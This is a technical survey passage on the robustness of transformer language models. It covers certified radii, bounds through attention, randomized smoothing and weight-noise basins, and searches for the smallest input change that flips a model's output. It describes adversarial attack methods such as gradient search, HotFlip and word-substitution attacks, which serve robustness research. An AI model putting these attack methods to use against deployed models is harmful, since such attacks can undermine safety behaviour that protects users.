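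The radius is usually larger if each lead $z_k - z_j$ has its own constant $L_j$, which limits how fast that lead can change. The decision then holds for perturbations up to the smallest value of $(z_k - z_j)/L_j$. For the decoding matrix alone, $L_j$ is $\|w_k - w_j\|$, and this radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary.

### Why attention has no global constant

Attention is the hardest part of the network to bound in this way. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large.

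A simplified version of their argument uses three scalar tokens, $0$, $R$ and $-R$. The score between two tokens is their product, and each token's value is the token itself. The first token's scores are all 0, so the head averages the three tokens and outputs 0 at that position. Now set $R = 100$ and move the first token from 0 to 0.01. Its scores for the other two tokens become 1 and −1, their weights become 0.67 and 0.09, and the output jumps to 57.5. When the first token is 0, the derivative of the output with respect to it is $\tfrac13 + \tfrac23R^2$, which grows without bound as $R$ increases.

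Bounded inputs rule this out, and normalization supplies them. If all the learned gains are 1, the normalization in Llama and Qwen models gives every vector a length of $\sqrt d$, about 27.7 in 768 dimensions. For $n$ tokens of length at most $R$, Castin and colleagues prove that one attention head satisfies

$$\mathrm{Lip} \le \sqrt3\,\|V\|\,\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1) + n},$$

where $V$ is the value matrix, $A$ combines the query and key matrices and includes the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, and $\|\cdot\|$ is the largest factor by which a matrix stretches a vector. For a fixed $R$, the bound grows like $\sqrt n$.

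The bound is also large. By their estimates for pretrained BERT and GPT-2, $\|A\|R^2$ is at least in the hundreds. If it is 100, $\|V\| = 1$ and there are 100 tokens, the bound is about 3,500. For a text generator, where each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, $4n+1$ becomes $n+1$ and the bound is about 1,700.

The $\sqrt n$ comes from measuring the whole sequence at once. Suppose every position puts all its attention on the same token. If that token's value moves by 0.1, then all $n$ outputs move by 0.1, and for 100 tokens the combined change has norm $\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$. A next-token decision depends on only one position of the last layer. For a single position, the same derivative calculation gives a bound of $\|V\|(1 + 3\|A\|R^2)$ for any sequence length, which is 301 with these numbers. Earlier layers still need the bound for all positions, because later layers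 can attend to any of them.

Castin and colleagues also measured local constants on real text, using passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles. In BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2, the constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long. In pretrained GPT-2, it sometimes grew faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer inputs also had longer vectors after normalization. This is consistent with the theorem, which holds $R$ fixed.

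Growth like $\sqrt n$ can occur in these networks. The constant grew at this rate when the attention layers received artificial inputs with one vector at one point and all the others at a second point. These vectors need not correspond to any text, but a proof that covers every vector in a ball has to allow for them.

Normalization can enlarge a change to its input, by a factor of up to 27.7 for a vector of length 1 in 768 dimensions with gains of 1. A bound for attention on normalized inputs must be multiplied by this factor before it applies to vectors in the residual stream.

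### What multiplying the layers costs

If one function stretches distances by at most 3 and the next by at most 4, together they stretch them by at most 12. A constant for the whole network therefore follows from multiplying the constants of its layers. Suppose each of 24 layers has a constant of 5, which is modest next to the attention bounds above. The product is $5^{24} \approx 6 \times 10^{16}$, and a margin of 5 certifies a radius of

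$$\frac{5}{\sqrt2 \times 5^{24}} \approx 6 \times 10^{-17}.$$

Adding a number this small to 1 in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic gives exactly 1, so the certificate covers no change a computer could make to an embedding entry of size 1. A constant of 1.1 per layer would give a radius of 0.36, which is why some researchers deliberately build models with small constants.

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants assumes that the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose the first layer stretches horizontal distances by a factor of 5 and shrinks vertical ones to a fifth, while the second does the opposite. Together they leave all distances unchanged, so the true constant is 1, but the product is 25.

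### Using a constant only where it holds

A constant that holds only near the input avoids some of this pessimism. To keep the certified step inside the region where the constant holds, an assessor chooses a ball of radius $r$, computes a constant $L(r)$ for the whole ball, and certifies

$$\min\!\left(r,\ \frac{g}{\sqrt2\,L(r)}\right).$$

Suppose $g = 1$ and $L(r) = 1 + 10r$. The best choice is a ball of radius about 0.22, for which the formula gives a radius equal to the ball's own. With the constant at the centre, which is 1, the formula gives a radius of 0.71. But the constant for a ball of that size is about 8.1, which certifies only 0.09. A ball of radius 0.1 has a constant of 2, for which the formula gives 0.35, but the certificate extends only to 0.1 because the constant is valid only within the ball.

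Dividing the margin by the derivative at a single point skips this step. Du and Ma (2026), in *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion*, tested such a radius on a model that generates continuous vectors and turns them into tokens at the end. They found violations of the radius, so they treat it as a diagnostic, not a certificate. It can still help rank decisions by likely fragility.

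### Intervals through one attention head

Bound propagation starts from the set of allowed embeddings and goes through the network one operation at a time, computing a set that contains every value the network could produce. The simplest version computes an interval for each number.

Suppose a head's tokens are single numbers. The perturbed token's embedding $x$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, its query is $x$, and its key is $2 - x$. It attends to itself and to a fixed token whose key is 0. Its score for itself is $x(2-x) = 1 - (x-1)^2$, which lies between 0.96 and 1. Interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of the query and the key, both 0.8 to 1.2, so it bounds their product between 0.64 and 1.44. This interval is 20 times as wide as the true range because the calculation ignores that the key falls as the query rises.

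The softmax can lose more. Bounding the exponential, the sum and the division separately puts the token's weight on itself between 0.36 and 1.46, although no weight can exceed 1. The token's own exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator, and this calculation treats the two appearances as if they could vary independently. Ataei gives the exact range for score intervals. If each score $s_l$ lies between $s_l^{\text{lo}}$ and $s_l^{\text{hi}}$, then

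$$\frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne j}e^{s_l^{\text{hi}}-s_j^{\text{lo}}}} \;\le\; a_j \;\le\; \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\ne j}e^{s_l^{\text{lo}}-s_j^{\text{hi}}}}.$$

A weight is largest when its own score is at the top of its interval and all the other scores are at the bottom of theirs. In the example, the formula gives a range of 0.65 to 0.81, while the true range is 0.72 to 0.73. All the remaining error comes from the product.

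The weights then multiply the values. If both tokens have a value of 10, the output is always 10, because the weights add up to 1. But separate intervals for the two weights allow any output from 8.5 to 11.5. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) removes this error by computing the exact worst case for fixed values and score intervals. Ataei explains that the output is largest when tokens with values above some cut-off have their maximum scores and the rest have their minimum scores. Sorting the $n$ tokens by value leaves only $n + 1$ cut-offs to try.

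Even then, the bound loses some precision because score intervals can't capture the link between a token's score and its value. Both depend on the token's embedding, and a movement that raises the score may lower the value. The bound therefore combines the token's best value with its highest attention weight, even though there may be no input that produces both.

### Linear bounds and zonotopes

Linear bounds keep some of these connections by expressing each limit as a function of the input instead of a fixed number. For a query $q$ between $q^L$ and $q^U$ and a key $k$ between $k^L$ and $k^U$, the product $(q - q^L)(k^U - k)$ can't be negative. Multiplying it out gives

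$$qk \le k^U q + q^L k - q^L k^U.$$

The inequality $(q^U - q)(k - k^L) \ge 0$ gives a second upper bound, $k^L q + q^U k - q^U k^L$. In the example, the two upper bounds are $0.64 + 0.4x$ and $1.44 - 0.4x$. Each has a maximum of 1.12 over the allowed range, which is much closer to the true maximum of 1 than the interval bound of 1.44. The matching lower bounds both equal 0.96, the true minimum.

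Shi and colleagues always use the first kind of bound. Liu and colleagues, whose verification method gave the larger radii on six-layer classifiers, mix the two:

$$qk \le (1-\alpha)\,(\text{first bound}) + \alpha\,(\text{second bound}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

In the example, $\alpha = \tfrac12$ cancels the dependence on $x$ and leaves an upper bound of 1.04. A quick version of their method sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1 by a rule, which would give 1.12 here. A slower version adjusts every $\alpha$ in the network by gradient descent and stops once the lower bound on the final margin is positive. Any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the bound still holds if the optimization stops early, though it may be loose.

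The softmax also needs linear bounds, and their precision depends on how tight the bounds from the earlier steps are. A straight line between the curve's values at the interval's endpoints bounds the exponential from above. By a formula in Ataei's paper, the gap between this line and the curve grows roughly with the square of the interval's width. In the example, the largest gap for the interval from 0.64 to 1.44 is more than 400 times the largest gap for the true range.

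Zonotopes track how quantities depend on each other by writing them as linear functions of shared noise symbols, each between −1 and 1. Here the embedding is $x = 1 + 0.2\epsilon$ and the key is $1 - 0.2\epsilon$. Their sum is exactly 2, whereas interval arithmetic only bounds it between 1.6 and 2.4. Their product, the score, is $1 - 0.04\epsilon^2$, which is not linear. Since $\epsilon^2$ lies between 0 and 1, a zonotope can replace the product with $0.98 + 0.02\eta$, where $\eta$ is a new noise symbol. This gives the correct range, 0.96 to 1, but later steps treat $\eta$ as independent of $\epsilon$ and so can't use the score's dependence on the embedding.

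*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses a richer kind of zonotope that represents products of noise symbols exactly, so the query-key product adds no error in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT. The product still adds error in GPT-2 because a normalization step comes directly before it. The softmax, the normalization output and the feed-forward activation lose precision in both models.

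The shape of the starting set also matters. With a ball of radius 0.002, that paper's bounds were too loose to distinguish two BERT-tiny heads, but the bounds from sets built from groups of five paraphrases did distinguish them. A ball includes movements in every direction, most of which no paraphrase would produce.

### How large a model these methods can certify

Shi and colleagues established linear bounds for transformers in 2020, though the certified radii shrank quickly with depth. According to Liu and colleagues, Bonaert and others made certification faster and more precise in 2021 by using zonotopes adapted to several norms.

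Liu and colleagues have since certified whole classifiers with up to six layers and a width of 512, as well as TinyBERT, a compressed BERT with four layers. They ran 140 tests on each of ten models, perturbing one word at a time and measuring its movement in the sum norm. For TinyBERT, the optimized radius was up to about 2.7 times that of the older method, a somewhat smaller gain than for six layers. With one layer the methods performed similarly, since looseness had little chance to build up. These are the average times in seconds to find the largest certified radius on film reviews:

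| Model | Shi and colleagues' method | Rule for $\alpha$ | Optimized $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 | 0.09 | 5.8 |
| 3 layers | 1.05 | 1.76 | 102 |
| 6 layers | 11.4 | 12.6 | 974 |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 | 5.3 | 281 |

Sixteen minutes for one word in one review may be acceptable for a careful assessment, but the six-layer model is only half as deep as GPT-2 small. The classifiers built for these tests also use a simplified normalization that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the results don't cover that division, which real models use and which is hard to bound.

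Ataei certifies single attention heads in GPT-2 small against perturbations to their normalized input vectors. Each certificate bounds the head's output in one chosen direction, such as its direct contribution to a logit margin. The method bounds scores, weights and values together, which typically makes its bounds 4 to 20 times tighter than those of CROWN, a standard linear-bound method. As the perturbation radius shrinks, the bound's error falls quadratically while the output's range of movement falls linearly, so the bound is nearly exact for small perturbations.

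Computing these bounds is also slow. The median time per bound is 22 seconds when the head reads from position 4 and 382 seconds when it reads from position 12. Long prompts would take much longer. Solver error can also make a bound slightly too low, and then it guarantees nothing. In a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's answer to 230 of 60,154 problems was lower than an output that some allowed input could reach. Ataei corrects for this with a bound that stays valid even if the solver stops early.

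Ataei proves that finding a head's worst case is NP-hard with just two tokens if the query and a key both vary within boxes. For larger perturbations, where their score can vary over a range of 1.12 to 2, no efficient method can bound every such head to within half a percent of its output range unless P equals NP.

Swaps from a fixed list of words are easier to handle than boxes. Ten positions with eight candidate words each allow over a billion texts, but Ataei's method needs only about 640 query-key scores to find one head's exact worst case. It fixes the querying word, finds the worst choice for every other position, and repeats this for each possible querying word. The method requires the positions to vary independently, so for word swaps it applies directly only to the first layer, because in later layers every vector can depend on several words.

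An assessor can also lose precision in the last step, when comparing the logits. *Veriphi* (2026) runs quick attacks first and computes bounds only if they fail, which saves time on decisions that are easy to flip. It then certifies a decision if the lower bound on the winning logit exceeds the upper bound on every rival. Suppose the logits are $5 + 3\epsilon$ and $4 + 3\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ between −1 and 1. Their separate ranges, 2 to 8 and 1 to 7, overlap, so this test fails even though the first logit always leads by exactly 1. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the difference between the logits directly.

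### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing needs no information about the layers. The assessor adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every entry of the embeddings, runs the model, records its decision, and repeats this many times. The smoothed model returns the most frequent decision.

Let $p$ be the probability that the noisy model makes decision A. If the input moves by $\delta$, the noise is centred on a different point, but its distribution overlaps heavily with the old one, so $p$ can't fall arbitrarily fast. In the worst case, the model makes decision A everywhere on one side of a flat boundary and $\delta$ points straight at that boundary. The boundary must then lie $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ from the original input, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This gives the theorem that Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like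 Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, restate from earlier work:

$$p_{\text{new}} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\right).$$

With two classes, A keeps the majority as long as the right-hand side exceeds one half, which gives a certified radius of

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $p = 0.9$, the radius is 0.128. With more than two classes, an assessor can group all classes except the predicted one and use the same formula, but it gives no guarantee if $p$ is one half or less. This limit often matters for next-token decisions, where several continuations may be plausible.

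The method also gives a Lipschitz constant for any model, however steep. The probability $p$ can't change by more than $1/(\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma)$ per unit of distance, which is about 4 for $\sigma = 0.1$. In the example, this simpler bound would certify a radius of 0.100 instead of 0.128.

More noise doesn't always give a larger radius. If raising $\sigma$ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius falls from 0.128 to 0.105. For a single 768-dimensional embedding with $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise has a typical length of 2.8, about 22 times the certified radius of 0.128. The guarantee therefore requires the model to usually keep its decision under random movements much larger than the deliberate ones it covers.

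Nobody knows $p$ exactly, so the assessor has to estimate it from samples and use a lower confidence limit. Even if every run gives the same decision, the number of runs limits the radius. These are the values for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 99% confidence:

| Runs, all in agreement | Lower limit on $p$ | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.17 |
| 1,000 | 0.9954 | 0.26 |
| 100,000 | 0.99995 | 0.39 |

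Increasing the number of runs a thousandfold only slightly more than doubles the radius. Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples in their tests, which would take almost three hours per decision at a tenth of a second per run.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed model. Suppose the original model makes the wrong decision in a tiny region close to the input. The noise almost never moves the input there, so $p$ stays near 1 and the certified radius may include the whole region. The certificate is still correct because the majority vote doesn't change, but someone who runs the original model without noise gets no protection. Deploying the smoothed model requires many noisy runs for every decision, with a small chance that the sampled vote differs from the true majority.

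### Smoothing over words

The noise can also be word changes. Yang and colleagues measured how often random substitutions leave a label unchanged. A smoothed classifier turns the same kind of measurement into a guarantee by voting over the randomly changed texts. The guarantee depends on how much the random texts generated from two inputs overlap, so it doesn't require an embedding distance.

Suppose each word is replaced at random by one of the four words on its list, which includes the word itself. If an attacker swaps a word for another whose list has three of the same four words, the two distributions of random texts overlap by three quarters, so the swap can change at most 25% of the votes. A label with 90% of the votes keeps at least 65% after one swap, and the decision is certified. After two such swaps the overlap is $\tfrac34 \times \tfrac34 \approx 0.56$, so up to 44% of the votes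 can change and the decision is no longer certified. If all the words in a group share the same list, swaps within the group don't change the distribution, so the smoothed decision survives any number of them.

Hiding words protects against arbitrary replacements, not just listed ones. If each run hides each word independently with probability 0.9, a changed word can't affect the 90% of runs that hide it. With $k$ changed words, at most $1 - 0.9^k$ of the votes can change. For four words this is about 34%, so a label that starts with 90% of the votes is guaranteed to keep its majority after any four replacements, but not after five.

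This works only if the model can still decide when it sees a tenth of the text. Judging by the deletion experiments of Raiyan and colleagues, hiding words suits sentiment classification much better than mathematics. *Text-CRS* treats synonym swaps as embedding movements, so the distance between the original word and its synonym matters again.

### Noise in the weights

Chen and colleagues added the noise to the model's weights instead of its input. For several large models, performance hardly changed until the noise reached a certain level and then collapsed, a pattern they call a basin. Qwen2.5-7B's coding score was 0.88 without noise, 0.86 when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.002, 0.74 at 0.004, and 0 at 0.006. Larger models had wider basins. The 32-billion-parameter version's basin was almost twice as wide as the 7-billion version's.

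Within a basin, the model's wording often changed while its final answer stayed correct, so the basins describe stable task performance rather than stable text. They also describe movement of the weights in random directions. When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction, a small movement destroyed every ability they tested.

They get a guarantee for all directions by applying the smoothing theorem to the weights instead of the input. If the smoothed score is $p$, it stays above $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\Delta\|/\sigma)$ after any change $\Delta$ to the weights, including one made by further training.

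The step from weights to tokens uses the embedding matrix, which is itself part of the weights. Replacing one token with another changes the vector that enters the first layer, and so would overwriting the old token's row with the new token's row. A swap thus corresponds to a weight change whose length is the distance $d$ between the two embeddings. For several swaps, $d$ is the square root of the summed squared distances. The bound becomes

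$$p_{\text{new}} \ge \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{d}{\sigma}\right).$$

Chen and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-7B's smoothed safety score, the share of harmful requests it handles safely, is at least 0.9 at a noise level of $\sigma = 0.003$. The guaranteed score is 0.83 at an embedding distance of 0.001 and 0.61 at 0.003. It stays above 0.5 only for distances below $0.003 \times 1.28 \approx 0.0038$. (An appendix gives $\sigma$ as 0.03, which would raise this limit to 0.038, but the coding score had collapsed at a fifth of that noise level.) Chen and colleagues acknowledge that only a small fraction of token swaps have a negligible effect.

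They describe this step as a heuristic. The correspondence is exact if the old token occurs only where it is replaced, the new one occurs nowhere else in the prompt, and the model has a separate decoding matrix. If a word appears twice and only one copy changes, no single row change has the same effect. The bound also assumes that the rest of the text keeps its tokens, so it doesn't cover random capitalization, which can split a text into different tokens. A score of 0.9 averaged over many requests doesn't certify any single request. To do that, an assessor would have to measure $p$ separately for that request.

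The limit is so small because the noise disturbs all 7 billion weights, even though a token swap changes only one row of the embedding matrix. The total length of the noise is about 250, roughly 65,000 times the distance it certifies. Adding noise only to the embeddings gives the same formula and leaves the other weights intact, so the model may tolerate a much larger $\sigma$, which would give a correspondingly larger radius.

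## Searching for the smallest change that flips the output

A certified radius is a lower bound on the size of the smallest change that flips the model's decision. Searching for a change that does flip it gives an upper bound, the attack radius. Running the model on the changed input confirms the flip.

### Following the gradient of the margin

The gradient of the margin $m$, which also serves for scoring tokens, predicts how far away a flip is. A small step directly against the gradient lowers the margin by about $\|\nabla m\|$ per unit of distance, so the predicted distance is

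$$\frac{m}{\|\nabla m\|}.$$

If the margin $m$ is 2 and its gradient has norm 8, the smallest step that brings the margin to zero under a linear approximation is $-\tfrac{2}{64}\nabla m$, which has length $\tfrac{2}{64} \times 8 = 0.25$.

The prediction is exact only if the margin falls in a straight line, so the assessor checks it by running the model on the moved embedding. For example, the margin there might be 0.5 instead of 0, and the gradient norm might now be 5. The same formula then predicts a flip after another 0.1, at a total distance of at most 0.35 from the original embedding. DeepFool finds small changes to images by repeating this kind of step.

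To search within a fixed budget $r$, an assessor can use projected gradient descent:

1. Start from a random point within distance $r$ of the original embedding.
2. Compute the gradient of the margin and take a small step against it.
3. If the total movement $\delta$ is now longer than $r$, shrink it back to length $r$. (For a budget in the maximum norm, cut each entry back to the range from $-r$ to $r$.)
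4. Run the model and stop if the decision has flipped. Otherwise go back to step 2.
5. After a set number of steps without a flip, restart from a new random point.

Restarts help because the margin can have many local minima, and a single descent may end in one where the margin is still positive. Once a search succeeds, the assessor lowers the budget and searches again. Suppose the first flip is at 0.35. If later searches fail at 0.18, succeed at 0.26 and fail at 0.22, the attack radius is at most 0.26. The failure at 0.22 doesn't prove that the decision is safe at that distance.

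The nearest flip may also be to a token other than the runner-up, as in the three-token example for the final layer. If the winner leads the runner-up by 2 and another token by 3, and the gradients of those leads have norms of 8 and 20, the predicted distances to a flip are 0.25 and 0.15. This is a reason to run the search separately for several leading rivals.

When many tokens move at once, each one needs to move much less to flip the output. If 20 tokens each have a gradient norm of 8, moving each by 0.0125 lowers the margin by 0.1 per token, which removes the full margin of 2.

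*Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* describes this setting for text generators. The search changes the vectors just after the embedding layer and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The 2023 paper also reports changing the vectors in later layers, but only in exploratory runs.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* used both proof and search to test whether a small perturbation could change the token that an attention head favours. In a 16-dimensional model, at all six perturbation radii, the share of cases that the proof certified as stable matched the share in which the search found no change, so hardly any cases remained undecided. In GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the proof certified 41.1% of cases and the search found no change in 90.9%, which left about half the cases neither proved stable nor shown to be unstable.

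### Why random noise rarely finds the flip

Take the same embedding, with a margin of 2 and a gradient norm of 8, and assume that it has 768 entries and that the margin really does fall in a straight line. Random steps mostly miss the harmful direction here too, as they do at the final layer: one of length 0.25 typically changes the margin by only $8 \times 0.25/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.07$. These are the chances that a random step flips it:

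| Length of the random step | Compared with the shortest flip | Chance of a flip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 time | practically zero |
| 1 | 4 times | about one in a trillion |
| 2.5 | 10 times | 0.3% |
| 5 | 20 times | 8% |
| 25 | 100 times | 39% |

A million random steps of length 1 would almost certainly produce no flips, even though a step of length 0.25 in the right direction would flip the output.

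For a linear classifier with 2,500 dimensions, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found that random noise had to be at least 15 times as large as the worst-case change before it flipped the output more than 1% of the time. The calculation behind the table gives about 21 for the same case.

*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that confining an adversary to a random $m$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space increases the distance to a flip by a factor of about $\sqrt{d/m}$ for linear classifiers. An adversary who controls only 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a change only about ten times as large. The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much a short list of replacement words restricts an attacker. Seven alternatives to a word span at most seven directions, so in 768 dimensions the factor is about 10, and the distance of 0.25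 becomes about 2.6. The attacker is actually more restricted than this, because only the seven points are available and not the space between them.

Random edits to a prompt may not behave like random directions, though. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) finds that random edits that keep the meaning shift the average output of a model's components, which it calls perturbation-induced bias. This shift doesn't cancel as edits accumulate. If 100 independent edits each lower a margin by 0.05 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total drop averages 5, with a standard deviation of 1. The earlier formula for irrelevant text assumed an average push of zero, so it would miss the average drop of 5.

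### From distances to tokens

An assessor has to compare an attack radius of 0.25, like a certified radius, with the distances between real token embeddings. For a 1,000-token prompt, a 50,000-token vocabulary and 768-dimensional embeddings, computing the distance from each prompt token to every row of the embedding matrix takes about 38 billion multiplications. A modern GPU can do this in well under a second.

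*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* measured the distance from each token in BERT-tiny to its nearest neighbour in the maximum norm. The smallest distance was 0.030 and the median was 0.106. The certified balls had radii of 0.001 to 0.002, at most 7% of the smallest distance, so none of them contained a second token. Such a certificate covers rounding errors and other small numerical disturbances, but not typos or synonyms.

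Many tokenizers attach a space to the word after it, so "hi" at the start of a text and "hi" in the middle of a sentence are different tokens with separate embeddings. Chen and colleagues report that the embeddings of such pairs often lie close together, as do those of some punctuation marks. The two versions of a word probably end up with similar embeddings because they mean the same thing and appear in similar contexts during training. A certified ball whose only other token is the same word with a space in front offers little protection against different wording.

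*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) used a BERT sentiment classifier and replaced tokens in film reviews with their nearest neighbours by angle. Replacing punctuation marks and numbers shifted the embedding least, and replacing rare words shifted it more than replacing common ones. A ball of fixed radius around a token's embedding is therefore more likely to contain a replacement for a comma than for an unusual adjective. The tokens with the smallest shifts were almost the same under the sum, Euclidean and maximum norms (correlations of 0.99).

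A swap's effect on the margin depends on its direction as well as its distance, so the nearest token is often not the most dangerous. For a swap from embedding $e$ to $e'$, the predicted change in the margin is $\nabla m \cdot (e' - e)$. If the gradient norm is 8, a token at distance 0.5 that lies almost at right angles to the harmful direction (cosine 0.05) lowers the margin by 0.2. A token at distance 1.2 that points more towards that direction (cosine 0.25) lowers it by 2.4, which is enough to predict a flip.

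Typos are hard to model as bounded changes to the embeddings because they can change the number of tokens. A tokenizer might keep "excellent" as one token but split "excelent" into "ex", "cel" and "ent". The missing letter then replaces one token, inserts two more and moves all the later tokens two positions along. No ball around the original embeddings covers such a change, whatever its radius. *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), which trains models on varied splits, reports that splitting even unchanged text differently cuts the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8%.

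### Searching over real words

Text is discrete, so a search can't move gradually from one word to another. Most attacks on text classifiers instead rank the words by importance, list replacements for the top one, and discard those that break the grammar or change the meaning. They then run the model on the remaining candidates, keep the one that lowers the margin most, and repeat with the next word until the label flips. Afterwards, an assessor can restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that doesn't undo the flip. This often leaves a smaller change than the search first found.

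The main techniques date from 2018 to 2020. HotFlip (2018) used gradients to choose replacements, other work from that year used genetic algorithms, and TextFooler (2020) ranked words by importance. BERT-Attack (2020) used a language model to suggest words that fit the context. Tuck and Verma (2026) write in *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* that such attacks still often succeed more than 90% of the time against state-of-the-art transformers while preserving the meaning.

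Tuck and Verma also looked for traces that such attacks leave. They masked up to 20 words of each text, one at a time, and measured how much the text's average final vector moved. It moved 1.9 times as much for attacked texts as for ordinary ones. They attribute this to the altered words, but the ratio was 1.88 when they picked the words to mask at random and 1.93 when they picked them by gradient. The whole text therefore seems unusually sensitive. One likely reason is that these searches stop as soon as the label flips, which leaves the attacked text only a small margin past the boundary.

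Gradients can speed up a search for replacement words, but they are a poor substitute for running the model. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a version of HotFlip on GPT-2 small, replacing tokens at a random 30% of positions. At each position, they used the gradient to shortlist the tokens predicted to raise the model's loss (average negative log-probability per token) the most, then ran the model on every shortlisted token and kept the one that gave the highest loss. Random replacements gave a loss of 8.52. The loss was 8.91 with one token on the shortlist, 11.03 with 50 and 11.65 with 100. Using the token ranked first by the gradient gave only about a sixth of the gain from testing 50 candidates, presumably because swapping a whole token is too large a step for a linear prediction. The loss was still rising at 100 candidates, so even the strongest search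 had probably not found the worst case.

Chan and colleagues repeated the comparison on three larger GPT-2 models and two Qwen2.5 models, with shortlists of 50. As a control, they put random tokens at the same positions that the attack had changed. They measured the change in the output text by normalized edit distance, which is 0 for identical texts and 1 for entirely different ones. With up to 5% of tokens replaced, the distance in all six models was 0.24 to 0.26 for the chosen tokens and 0.18 for random ones. At 30%, the choice of tokens made less difference, with distances of 0.61 to 0.64 for chosen tokens and 0.57 to 0.58 for random ones.

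Even small changes that were not found by search can flip a model's answers. In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh changed only the names of people or the format of numbers in 677 school mathematics problems, so the right answers stayed the same. Between 28.8% and 45.1% of the answers flipped across three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Changing the number format had a larger effect than changing the names. These rates are for one or two fixed rewrites, so an assessor who tried many rewrites of each problem and counted any flip would expect higher rates.

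### Flipping a decision with one token

Sharply focused attention should make a model's output easy to flip, because the output then depends mostly on a single token. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, argue that training tends to produce such focus even when the task doesn't require it. They analyze a simplified attention head whose scores and value vectors are both trainable. At the start, all tokens get equal weight, but one has a value slightly more useful for the task. Training raises that token's score and therefore its weight. The higher weight speeds up the training of its value vector, which raises its score further. For a standard classification loss, they prove that the weight on this token approaches 1.

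They tested the consequences on a highly redundant task. The vocabulary is divided into four groups, one for each label, and every token in a sequence comes from the group for that sequence's label. Any single token is therefore enough to determine the label, and a model that spread its attention evenly would not need to depend on any particular one.

The test takes two sequences with different labels and finds the token in each that a given head attends to most. It swaps these two tokens and checks whether each prediction changes to the label of the incoming token. Varre and colleagues report the highest flip rate over all heads and layers. A softmax transformer with one layer and one head was easy to flip, although every other token in the sequence still pointed to the original label. The effect gradually vanished as they added heads and layers. They attribute this to each head still focusing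 sharply, but on a different token. If four heads with equal weight attend to different tokens, one swap changes one vote in four.

The decline may be partly due to the test. It changes only the token that ranks highest in one head, and the replacement is whatever token the other sequence supplies. In a model with several heads, the most damaging swap might replace a token that ranks second in all of them. The smallest version of the task has ten ordinary tokens per sequence and 30 tokens from the other groups, so trying all 300 single swaps on each sequence would show exactly how many sequences one swap can flip. The mixed sequences also never occur in training, where all tokens agree, and the task doesn't define a right answer for them. Following the majority is the natural choice, but the model never had to learn to do so.

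### How typos, random tokens and shuffling spread

Chan and colleagues also measured ordinary corruption, using 300 passages from Wikipedia. These are their results for GPT-2 small, whose loss on the clean text was 3.92:

| Change | Output change at 5% | Output change at 30% | Loss at 5% | Loss at 30% | Loss at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random characters | 0.54 | 0.88 | 6.10 | 7.21 | 6.73 |
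| Keyboard typos | 0.51 | 0.80 | 5.91 | 7.19 | 6.96 |
| Random tokens | 0.18 | 0.58 | 4.81 | 8.57 | 10.24 |
| Synonyms | 0.13 | 0.42 | 4.21 | 5.43 | 6.07 |
| Shuffled tokens | 0.11 | 0.39 | 4.37 | 6.02 | 6.93 |

At 5%, typos change the output far more than random tokens do, but the typo rate counts characters and the random-token rate counts tokens. Changing 5% of characters alters about 23% of five-letter words, so the output change of 0.51 for 5% typos is closer to what one would expect from replacing a quarter of the tokens. The table gives 0.58 for replacing 30% of them.

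The loss is also hard to interpret because it includes the perturbed text. A token drawn at random from GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 has an average surprise of at least 10.8, whatever the model predicts. At a rate of 5%, the random tokens therefore account for at least 0.34 of the 0.89 increase in loss, even if they don't affect predictions of other tokens. Including the perturbed text may also explain why the loss for random characters falls as the rate rises from 30% to 50%, since heavily corrupted text breaks into short fragments that can be easier to predict than whole words.

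The perturbations begin to do damage at different layers. *Input Perturbations Propagate Differently* compared the internal vectors of GPT-2 small before and after each change. With few random tokens or light shuffling, the early layers stayed close to the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The vectors drifted apart in later layers, most sharply around layers 6 and 7 for random tokens. Random characters immediately lowered the similarity in the early layers to about 0.7. Part of that drop is an artefact, because a typo that adds a token misaligns the positions being compared. Shuffling and random tokens don't cause this misalignment, and at a rate of 50% the similarity was 0.80 to 0.85 for shuffling and 0.60 to 0.70 for random tokens.

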